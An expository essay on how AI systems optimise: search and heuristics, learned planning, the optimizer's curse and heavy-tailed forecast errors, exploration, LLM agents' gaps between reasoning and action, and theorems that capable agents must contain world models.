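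Computational complexity theory studies this difference between evaluating a solution and finding one. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is choosing some of 168 numbers so that they add up to a given total. Anyone can check an answer by adding. But if the numbers have fifty digits each, no known method finds an answer quickly in every case, and a method that did so for lists of any length would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Better forecasts wouldn't help find an answer, because adding up the chosen numbers already predicts their total perfectly.

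Such hardness results are about the worst case, and many real problems are easier. If the 168 numbers have only three digits each, a computer can list the totals that the first few numbers can reach, extend the list one number at a time, and finish in seconds. The list stays short because so many different selections share the same total.

Greenhouse schedules have a similar structure. If each hour's temperature depended only on that hour's weather and vents, the controller could choose each hour's vent position separately, using 336 evaluations. A real greenhouse retains heat, so the hours affect each other, but perhaps only through the current temperature. Suppose the controller distinguishes 60 temperatures. It can start with the last hour of the week, record the best vent position for each temperature, and then work backwards one hour at a time, using the results it has already recorded.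 This takes 168 × 60 × 2 = 20,160 evaluations and finds the best of all 3.7 × 10^50 schedules.

The method, known as dynamic programming, works only if a short summary captures everything that matters about the past. A hundred greenhouses on a shared power line have about 10^178 combinations of temperatures, too many for any computer to list. The owner could give each greenhouse a fixed power allowance and plan it separately, but the result might be much worse than the best joint plan.

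### Heuristics

If a problem doesn't split neatly into parts, a search can still use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a situation is from the goal. Classical planning is a good setting for measuring how much heuristics help. The planning program receives an exact description of the world, a clear goal and a list of actions that always work, so if it runs out of time, the cause is the search.

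In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the same planning program with different heuristics on 720 tasks from eight domains. The program had 30 minutes per task and always chose to explore next the situation with the lowest heuristic estimate.

| Guidance | All tasks solved (of 720) | Blocksworld (of 90) | Sokoban (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 6 | 24 |
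| FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic | 243 | 24 | 31 |
| Heuristics written by the language model DeepSeek R1 | 373 | 66 | 30 |

For each domain, DeepSeek R1 wrote 25 candidate heuristics as Python programs, and the researchers kept the one that did best on a set of smaller training tasks. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the chosen heuristic adds 1 for every misplaced block and 2 for each block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others adds 7. The heuristic is crude and can overestimate the number of moves, but it nearly tripled the number of tasks solved compared with FF.

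Blocksworld also has an easy strategy, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes through a maze, has no simple strategy, and the language model's heuristic did no better than the standard one. Even with the best heuristics, the program failed on almost half of all tasks.

### Learned proposals

A program can also cut down a search by learning which options are worth considering. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, used a neural network to suggest promising moves in board games and to estimate who was winning. It simulated thousands of continuations before each move and concentrated on those that looked best so far. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* introduced its successor, MuZero, in 2019. MuZero also learned its own model of each game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the same network consistently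 played better with search than without it.

MuZero used search to choose its moves, but also to improve the moves the network learned from and the experience the program collected. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) measured these contributions separately by switching them off. Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Searching at test time added only a little in most environments, though it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum.

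Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, measured the effect of search on a fixed model more directly. They trained a language model on game records until it could predict the board after each move and estimate the chance of winning. Without search, it reached a chess rating of about 2923. Simulating 100 continuations per move raised this to 2988, and 2,000 continuations raised it to 3209. A lead of 286 points corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the version without search. (These ratings are estimates from games against the chess engine Stockfish, and the searching versions were too slow for the time limits that the rating scale assumes.)

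Between 100 and 2,000 continuations, each doubling of the search added about 50 points, so each further gain of the same size took twice as much searching as the last. Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write out a search tree before choosing a move. In one position, the model first favoured the wrong move, then found the only winning one after looking a step further ahead.

General-purpose language models can now do some of this planning without a separate search program. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new planning tasks and no tools, and used a separate program to check every plan. They have since updated the paper with newer models.

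| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, the best of three classical planners | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The random names test whether a model relies on familiar words such as "truck" and "drive". Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains anyway, so memories of similar puzzles may have helped it there. In the four it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names.

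Both kinds of planner left about a third of the tasks unsolved, but they failed in different domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in one domain and only 16 in another, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23 and 31. The language models also used orders of magnitude more computing power, and they can't guarantee that a plan is valid or that they will find one if it exists. The tasks accepted any working plan, but finding the shortest one is harder, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage there.

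The huge number of possible plans doesn't rule out general optimisation, because decomposition, heuristics and learned proposals make many large problems manageable. But these methods work by exploiting structure in the problem, and a system's ability to do that is separate from its ability to forecast the result of a given plan.

### The winner's forecast

More search can make a system worse if its forecasts contain errors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that MuZero kept improving at Go and Gomoku as it simulated more continuations, but got worse at Ms. Pac-Man once it simulated thousands. Errors in the learned model probably caused this drop by building up over the simulations.

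Choosing the plan with the highest forecast value also favours plans whose value has been overestimated. Suppose the controller compares 1,000 plans whose true values V follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each forecast is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and has the same distribution. The forecasts are unbiased because the errors average zero.

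The highest of 1,000 standard normal values is 3.24 on average. The forecasts are more spread out than this, with a standard deviation of √2, so the best forecast averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.6. Half of the variance in the forecasts comes from the errors, which gives

E[V | U] = U/2

and the chosen plan is therefore worth only 2.3 on average. The overestimate grows with the number of plans:

| Plans compared | Forecast for the chosen plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan |
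|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the name for this effect, the optimizer's curse, to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. The effect follows from the general inequality that the expected value of the highest forecast is at least as high as the highest expected value of any single forecast.

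*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several quantities that people call the winner's curse. With 1,000 plans, the winning forecast exceeds the chosen plan's own value by 2.3 and the value of the truly best plan by 1.3. The regret from picking the wrong plan is only 0.9. If a controller has to pick one of the 1,000 plans, regret is the quantity that matters. The overestimate of 2.3 matters if the controller can also reject them all, or if someone has relied on the forecast.

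Experts often overlook the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from a leading management journal that used data to design decision rules. All but two estimated the benefits with a method that is subject to the winner's curse. The usual defences include accurate models, randomised data and splitting the sample, but Bastani and colleagues show that no combination of them removes the curse.

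The controller can correct the overestimate by halving every forecast. This doesn't change which of the 1,000 plans looks best, but it helps the controller compare that plan with a safe alternative. If a familiar schedule is certain to be worth 3, the corrected controller will keep it, while the uncorrected one will switch to a plan worth 2.3.

Caution can also change the ranking when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan has a forecast of 2 and a typical error of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has a forecast of 3 and a typical error of 2. The right correction multiplies each forecast by 1/(1 + error²), which gives 1.6 for the familiar plan and 0.6 for the unfamiliar one.

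Re-testing improves the choice itself. If the controller gets a second forecast for every plan, with errors independent of the first, and picks the plan with the highest average, the chosen plan is worth 2.6 instead of 2.3. Re-testing only the hundred plans with the best first forecasts would do almost as well. But running the same model again would repeat its mistakes, so a trial in the real greenhouse is more useful.

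### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one. Suppose the chance that an error is larger than x, in either direction, is 1/x² for every x above 1. With 1,000 plans, the highest forecast is then typically about 27, but the chosen plan's true value is only about 0.1 on average. The forecast is almost entirely error, because true values hardly ever exceed 4 and an error of 27 is not unusual among 1,000 plans. With a million plans, the highest forecast is about 30 times larger, but the chosen plan's average true value falls below 0.01.

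*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general result of this kind:

lim_{t→∞} E[V | X + V ≥ t] = E[V]

If we accept only plans with a forecast of at least t, and keep raising t, the accepted plans end up no better on average than plans picked at random. The theorem requires the error to be independent of the true value, the true value to have a finite average, and the error's tail to be sufficiently heavier than the true value's. (It also requires a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail, which roughly means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it.)

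Halving the forecasts would not help here. A cautious controller should treat extreme forecasts as unreliable and often choose a plan with a forecast value of 3 over one with a forecast value of 30. Averaging two forecasts doesn't help much either, because one large error still dominates the average. Taking the lower of two independent forecasts works better, because both forecasts rarely overestimate the same plan by a large amount. Among 1,000 plans, this reduces the largest upward error from about 27 to about 4.

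How heavy the tails are depends on the system and the task, and independence is a strong assumption. But large errors are especially likely for plans unlike anything in the system's experience, and a wide search considers many such plans. The forecasts therefore have to be accurate for the plans that the search selects, not just on average.

### Trying things out

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model was less accurate for ways of playing that differed from those in its training data, which limited how much planning could improve on the policy it had already learned. In the Atari game Breakout, planning worked better with more simulations but never beat the learned policy alone. A program has to try other ways of playing to learn about them, and choosing to do so has drawbacks.

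Suppose the greenhouse controller can use its vents for a reliable reward of 0.6 a day or try a new misting system. The misters have a 0.3 probability of giving 0.9 every day and otherwise give 0.2 every day, so their expected reward is 0.41 a day. If only one day remains, the vents are better. But a one-day trial would show how well the misters work, and the controller could then use the better option, for an average of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 a day. The trial therefore increases the expected total reward if at least four days remain, including the trial day.

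An agent that evaluates complete plans, as AIXI does, will make this trial without a separate instruction to explore. The full calculation is usually impractical, so programs use simpler rules. A standard one, the upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the action gets more trials. One version uses a bonus of 1/√n after n trials, so an action with an average of 1.13 after three trials scores 1.71. An untried action has an infinite score, so the program tries every action once.

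UCB is designed to favour actions that may be worse than they look, which makes sense when a mistake does little harm and can be reversed. If the controller can try the misters for a day and switch back, a mistake means one poor day. If the choice is permanent, or a bad result would kill the crop, it makes more sense to follow the earlier advice and be cautious about overestimates.

### Knowing and doing

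A system might find the right action and still take another. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a game where a language model repeatedly presses one of several coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards around its own fixed average, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible in 50 presses.

The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB rule, compute the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games and counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the same button as the real algorithm did. This happened in 87% of cases. Yet when its reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the greedy choice, the button with the best score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives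 the greedy share as 64%.)

The model thus failed mostly because it explored too little. In ten-button games where it chose its own strategy, it tried only 6.5 buttons on average. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did nearly as well as UCB, so it could choose well once it had the information.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. After training, both lost less reward compared with always pressing the best button. The share of buttons that the 2-billion model tried rose by 12%, and an extra reward for untried buttons during training raised that share from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses, training raised the 2-billion model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Training improved play, but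 the researchers had measured the gap between reasoning and action in the 27-billion model, which they didn't train this way.

*PaperGuide* (2026) applied a similar button test to a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training it as an agent that reads research papers. When its reasoning was correct, the model took the correct action 41.6% of the time before training and 50.3% after. Even after training, its reasoning was correct in only 16.5% of cases, so the improvement concerns a small part of its behaviour.

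The problem isn't confined to these small models. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asked systems factual questions about the same situations in which they had to act. Failure to act on known facts was the largest source of error for every strong system in the study, including a reasoning model. Its causes included failing to combine facts and following irrelevant cues. In one set of household tasks, a system read the situation almost perfectly, yet stating the next sub-goal improved its results by 16 percentage points, an effect that no amount of extra facts matched.

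"Knowing" may not be the right word for all of this. A model might write out a familiar calculation that has little influence on its choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides some evidence that written reasoning does influence choices. When the researchers inserted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's action tended to follow the inserted reasoning. They also concluded that some failures arise in turning information into action, though their measurements can't identify the cause of each failure.

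Scaffolding can sometimes avoid the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they execute it themselves, and suggests having an ordinary program run it. The greenhouse controller already works like this, because its code sends the result of the comparison straight to the motor.

### Which gaps need another capacity

The case for treating search as a separate capacity is strong. The classical planning program had no weakness in its goal, forecasts or actions, but without a heuristic it solved only one task in six. Improving the original four capacities would not have helped it.

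An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could answer any question that has a definite answer, including "Which schedule will give the best week?", so one could object that search is really a kind of prediction. But a real predictor would have to do the search itself or rely on a shortcut it had already learned, so the same difficulty would arise inside the predictor.

The other gaps seem to be matters of degree. Overestimates come from imperfect prediction, and a system can reduce the damage by tracking how wrong each forecast might be. Exploration follows from the decision rule if the system plans far enough ahead and its initial beliefs allow for surprises, although working out what to explore can require a lot of search. A system that fails to act on a good forecast is arguably less goal-directed, since its behaviour is less organised around the outcome it is supposed to bring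 about.

Even with search added to the list, strengthening one part doesn't always improve a system's choices. If its forecasts have heavy-tailed errors, a more powerful search will find more extreme errors and can make them worse. The quality of the forecasts therefore limits how much search is worth doing.

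## Whether a general optimiser must contain the four capacities

The argument so far has been that the four capacities together give general optimisation. The reverse claim is that anything able to steer many environments towards many goals must contain all four, whatever its designers intended. If so, nobody could build a general optimiser without, for example, a world model.

The Dovetail group's *Agent* argues for this informally. It considers a system that would move the world towards outcomes that rank higher in some ordering, in any of a wide variety of environments. Such a system needs outputs to affect each environment. It also needs inputs that reveal which environment it is in, because a sequence of actions that helps in one may do harm in another. To choose actions that suit that environment, it must have some kind of model of it.

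Opening the vents cools an ordinary greenhouse but heats one whose vents let in a boiler's exhaust, so no fixed schedule works in both. However, the argument that a general optimiser therefore needs a model is weaker than the arguments that it needs inputs and outputs. A controller could move the vents and move them back if the house gets warmer. This rule works in both greenhouses without describing either. The position of the vents then records which greenhouse the controller is in, so we could call it a one-bit model, but that is a very loose use of the word. To be useful, the claim that an optimiser needs a model has to specify how detailed the model must be.

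Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) shows, under strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its environment as orderly as possible has a deterministic policy. That policy could be the same action in every state, such as opening the vents every day, so the theorem doesn't prove that every good controller models what it controls, though people often cite it as proof. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and proves a more informative result.

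### Recovering a world model from a policy

Their environments have finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change. A world model, in their sense, is an approximation of these probabilities with a limit on its error.

The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, and join alternative sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

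The agent receives a goal as an input and doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal ψ of depth n or less, it only has to satisfy

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max_π P(π achieves ψ)

where δ is its failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.2 succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible policy would.

Now suppose that a greenhouse controller's command "open" opens closed vents with probability p, and otherwise they stay closed. An experimenter can find p from the controller's policy without ever watching the vents. The experimenter gives it goals of this form: show a green light and then have the command work at most r times in ten attempts, or show a red light and then have it work more than r times. The controller has to choose a light before it makes any attempts, so its choice reveals which result it treats as more likely. If p is 0.8, the chances are:

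| r | At most r attempts work | More than r attempts work | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Red |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Red |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Green |

A perfect controller switches from red to green at r = 8, the median number of successes. The median is always within 1 of 10p, so p must be between 0.7 and 0.9. With 100 attempts, the switch would come at 80, so p would be between 0.79 and 0.81.

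We can learn almost as much from an imperfect controller. If δ is 0.5, the controller must still show red at r = 7, because 0.32 is less than half of 0.68, and it must show green at r = 9. It can choose wrongly only at r = 8, so it switches from red to green at either 8 or 9.

Richens and colleagues prove that the same method recovers every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

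where P̂ is the estimate. For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.08 at depth 101 and 0.008 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would give away P to within 0.018 at the greater depth. An agent that achieves very long sequences of goals must therefore have learned its environment accurately, even if it usually fails.

The bound is weak for rare events. If the motor catches fire once in 1,000 attempts, a perfect agent at depth 101 could be wrong about that probability by 0.0045, more than four times the true value. So a model that covers only the common transitions can be enough for a limited agent.

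An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such model. If "open" is the command most likely to open the vents, sending it is the best choice whether it works 60% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even rough limits on the transition probabilities from agents that are optimal only for such goals.

They also tested the recovery method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. These environments are tiny, but the result suggests that good average performance may be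 enough for the method to work.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem shows that the policy determines the transition probabilities to within a known error, so learning the policy means learning at least that much about the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning one that avoids the difficulty of learning a model. But they state that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan.

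It also doesn't imply a separate module. A list with "red" for r = 0 to 7 and "green" for 8 and 9 would answer the experimenter as well as any planner could. The list contains an estimate of p, just as a bookmaker's odds contain an estimate of a horse's chances. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how a system can treat both world modelling and action selection as conditional prediction, without a separate model for each.

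The theorem also doesn't derive all four capacities. It assumes goal-directedness, because the agent pursues whatever goal it receives, and actuation, because the agent's actions change the state. It derives the agent's knowledge of what follows from each action. This knowledge amounts to interventional prediction only if P(s′ | s, a) equals P(s′ | s, do(a)), which Nayebi (2026) states as an explicit condition in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Nayebi also proves that even exact knowledge of these probabilities isn't generally enough to answer counterfactual questions.

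The theorem improves on older results about rational choice. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some beliefs, but those beliefs could be false. It may even be possible to attribute beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues start from the agent's success in its environment, so they recover facts about that environment.

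### Adapting to a changed environment

A general optimiser must handle different environments as well as different goals. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies the case in which the goal stays the same and the environment changes.

They describe the environment as a causal diagram, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, which earns some utility. A shift is an intervention on the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value or hiding it from the agent. The agent learns which shift has occurred and has to decide well without any practice.

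Suppose a program scores a point for correctly answering whether the day is hot or cool. On 30% of days it is hot, and the thermometer is right 90% of the time in either weather. When the thermometer shows "hot", the day is hot with probability 0.79, so the program should answer "hot". Then someone tells the program that they have forced the thermometer to show "hot" permanently. The reading no longer depends on the weather, so the best answer is "cool", because most days are cool. If thermometers controlled the weather, the best answer would still be "hot". The program's answer therefore shows whether it treats the weather as causing the reading or the reading as causing the weather, which records of the weather and the unforced readings could not show.

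Mixtures of shifts reveal the probabilities. Suppose the thermometer is hidden and someone makes the day hot with probability q, leaving the weather alone otherwise. The best answer changes from "cool" to "hot" when

q + (1 − q) · 0.3 = 0.5

which happens at q = 0.29. An experimenter who sees the program switch at that point can work backwards to the 0.3.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that always decides optimally under such shifts, and under every random mixture of them, has learned the full causal diagram and probabilities of everything that influences its utility. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by up to δ, the recovered model is approximate and may leave out weak causal links. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can find good decisions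 under these shifts.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision can't affect the environment, which suits a program that reports the weather but excludes the greenhouse controller. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments. For example, a variable that changes how much the utility varies, but not its average, doesn't affect the agent's choices. The proof also assumes that the agent is told about the shift. This strengthens the result, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder and requires at least the same knowledge.

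Adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does. An agent can't tell from a greenhouse's transition probabilities whether this hour's sunshine drives this hour's temperature or the reverse. It can pursue any goal in that greenhouse without knowing, but if someone installs a heater, it will need to know that warming the greenhouse doesn't cause sunshine.

### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

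Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent can see everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, as long as δ is below 0.5. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. In the greenhouse, the experimenter could ask the controller to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If p is 0.8, seven successes in a row have a probability of 0.21, one failure has a probability of 0.20, and eight successes in a row have a probability of 0.17. A perfect controller would choose seven successes over one failure, but one failure over eight successes. These two choices put p between 0.796 and 0.812.

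Cifuentes admits that the result for hidden states is odd. It applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real states and have no time limit. The agent can wander at random until it succeeds, perhaps without noticing. It only needs to know which alternative was more likely at the start. If the goals concerned only what the agent sees, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

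Nayebi uses bets to study hidden states and requires only good average performance. Suppose two greenhouses are at the same temperature now, but opening the vents earlier cooled one and heated the other. The probability that opening them again will cool the house is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A controller that remembers what happened can win 90% of its bets. One that treats the two histories alike wins half on average, however it bets. Low average regret therefore requires a memory that distinguishes such histories. A simple bet shows only whether the controller treats the probability as above one half, but choices between the bet and lotteries with known odds show what probability it assigns.

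*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct criticism. It proves that if an imperfect agent's actions depend only on its goal and the current state, no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that does 1% worse than the best policy at every step would succeed only 37% as often after 100 steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes a maximum depth. But an imperfect agent of this kind can't satisfy the theorem's assumption at ever greater depths with the same δ, so the claim that its model must become arbitrarily accurate is much weaker.

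Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent might know exactly what happens when it logs in to a website, a step the whole task depends on, and be wrong about pages it never visits. With ten attempts, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.8, their limit on the error is about 0.08. But the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it is better suited to testing an agent than to learning about the world from one. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that competence with a limited set of actions implies an accurate model of those actions only.

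### Lookup tables and reflexes

The agent structure problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent in a wide range of environments must also be built like one, with a world model, a mechanism for choosing actions and the other parts on Dovetail's list. Without further conditions, it need not be. A table could list the right action for every possible history, and a system that only looked up entries would behave exactly like the agent it copied.

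But such a table would be enormous. If the greenhouse has 60 distinguishable temperatures and the controller reads one each hour, there are about 5 × 10^42 possible histories after a day. After 45 hours there are about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Filling in the table would also require working out the right actions first. The missing structure may lie in whatever produced the table, much as with the thermostat and its designers. A theorem that derived agent structure from behaviour would therefore probably need to limit the size of the system or include the process that made it.

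Small tables can still do well at narrow tasks. The best weekly vent schedule, found by working backwards from the last hour, is a table with one vent position for each of 60 temperatures in each of 168 hours, or 10,080 entries. A controller could discard its world model and behave the same using only this table, but it could not take on a new goal, such as a target of 20 degrees instead of 25, without a new table. A model that lists the next temperature for either vent position, at each temperature and hour, has 20,160 entries and works for every goal. It therefore takes less space than separate tables once there are three or more goals (ignoring the planning program).

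Schultz and colleagues' chess model played strongly even without search, so a system can choose excellent moves by learned reflex, without comparing long plans. Vafa and colleagues' taxi models, trained on shortest paths, did well at a task too narrow to require a world model, and this limitation showed when the models were forced to take detours.

### Selection theorems

In 2021, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a programme of "selection theorems" to find out which structures a process such as evolution or machine learning tends to produce when it selects for performance. This approach doesn't need to exclude every logically possible system. The giant table, for example, may be possible, but no realistic training process would find it.

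Nayebi presents his results as selection theorems. They cover memory and also tasks that fall into separate groups, where low regret requires an agent to preserve the distinctions that matter within each group. He also proves that if two agents do nearly perfectly on the same tasks, and neither makes distinctions the tasks don't require, their memory states are the same except for their labels. In the greenhouse example, both agents would have one state for "vents cool the house" and another for "vents heat it", though they might encode those states differently.

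These proofs assume low regret and don't describe how training achieves it. "Memory" here means any function of the past that determines what the agent does, so a lookup table could have it too. The proofs show which distinctions a competent system must make, but not how it computes them. The required distinctions depend on the tasks, so the proofs don't imply that every capable system needs the same ones.

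### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, Catt and colleagues' theoretical agent, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. It chooses

a_t = argmax_a E[total reward | do(a), then act as ζ predicts]

where the expectation uses AIXI's mixture of possible environments, and ζ is a similar mixture of possible policies. The agent updates ζ by observing what it does.

In the earlier two-day greenhouse example, AIXI thinks the vents probably cool the house but may let in hot exhaust. Opening them on the first day has an expected reward of 0.68, and closing them 0.32. If Self-AIXI expects to choose at random on the second day, for an average reward of 0.5, it values opening the vents first at 1.18 and closing them first at 0.82, so it opens them. On the second day it knows which greenhouse it is in and takes the better action, for a reward of 0.8. Its true expected total is therefore 1.48, the same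 as AIXI's. Its estimate of 1.18 was too low, and the record of its own choices will improve its later predictions.

Self-AIXI can also choose badly because it underestimates how well it will act later. In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, climbing is worthwhile only if the agent then slides down. If Self-AIXI predicts less than about a 19% chance that it will slide once it reaches the top, it expects more reward over the next two rounds from resting at the bottom. It then never climbs and never learns that it would have slid down. A proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI has to rule out this kind of behaviour.

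Self-AIXI ranks futures by reward, predicts the effects of its actions and compares the actions available to it now. It therefore has all four capacities, even though it doesn't search through complete plans.

### One kind or a cluster of traits

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, regardless of anyone's interests. Gold is a standard example, but weeds are not a natural kind because they are just plants that gardeners don't want. *Agent* claims that agency, in its five-part sense, "carves nature at its joints". It cites as evidence that several lines of inquiry have arrived at the same concept.

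Sceptics regard agency as a useful label for a cluster of traits, such as maintaining a boundary, processing information and modelling oneself. They compare it to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. He argued that once we know all the physical and psychological connections, there is no further fact about whether someone is the same person. Similarly, once we know how a thermostat, a bacterium or a company represents its surroundings and selects its actions, there may be nothing left to discover about whether it is an agent.

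They also worry that treating agency as a natural kind encourages people to regard utility maximisation as its true form and everything else as an imperfect version. The usual argument for this view is that an agent without a utility function can be exploited. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge it a small fee for each swap until it is back where it started with less money. But an agent can avoid this without ranking all its options. Suppose a controller prefers more tomatoes to fewer and less fuel use to more, but has no preference between a larger crop and a smaller fuel bill. If it only gives up its current plan for a strictly better one, nobody can exploit it this way, yet no single utility function captures its preferences.

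Defenders of the concept of agency can accept all this, because agency doesn't have to mean utility maximisation. The concept can also have borderline cases and still be useful, as the concept of a species is in biology. *Agent* itself allows for degrees of agency, and suggests defining an ideal agent and measuring how far real systems are from it. The traits may also occur together because evolution and reinforcement learning both reward systems that sense their surroundings and act on them effectively.

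The published divisions of agency are only modest evidence of convergence, because most agree on little beyond goals and some kind of knowledge. The theorems are better evidence that some of the capacities occur together, at least in very capable systems. An agent that reliably achieves many long sequences of goals has to know what its actions do. Simple systems such as thermostats don't need this knowledge, so they can have one capacity without the others.

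If agency is a natural kind, the four-part list is a hypothesis about its structure, and finding three of the capacities in a system is a reason to expect the fourth. If agency is a cluster of capacities, an evaluator has to test for each one separately. The theorems imply that a system that competently pursues goals has a world model, but they don't imply that a system with a world model has goals.

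## Whether strong prediction can be kept apart from goals and action

A system that predicted extremely well and had no goals could forecast epidemics, assess new drugs or check the plans of other machines without trying to steer events itself. Some people doubt that anyone could build such a system, or keep it that way, because they think the capacities can't be separated. They could be making any of three claims. The conceptual claim is that one capacity entails another, so a strong predictor must have goals by definition. The developmental claim is that training a system for one capacity tends to produce another. The economic claim is that people will add whatever capacities are missing, because the complete system is worth more to them.

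### Whether prediction entails goals

Fornasiere and colleagues use a simulator of the planets to show that prediction without preference is possible in principle. The program applies the laws of physics to the planets' present positions to predict where they will be next year, and nothing in it ranks one arrangement of planets above another.

They also argue that training on log loss doesn't give a predictor a preference, whereas weighting the loss does. Suppose a weather forecaster's errors count double on hot days. If the true probability of a hot day is p, the forecast q with the lowest expected loss minimises

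−2p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

which gives q = 2p/(1 + p). With p at 0.5, the forecaster reports 0.67. The doubled weight favours one answer over the other for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Even so, this is a very thin sort of preference, since the forecaster does nothing to make hot days more common.

A subtler argument is that thinking itself consists of actions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern points out that a neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and which examples to learn from. He adds that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment. A strong predictor probably needs to make many such choices well. But a route planner that spends more time on difficult junctions only has to rank computations by how much they improve the answer, without ranking the states of the roads. A system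 can therefore search hard for correct answers without having a goal for the world outside it, though training might still give it one.

### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) makes the best-known case for leaving out action. He was evaluating a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and complained that it had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

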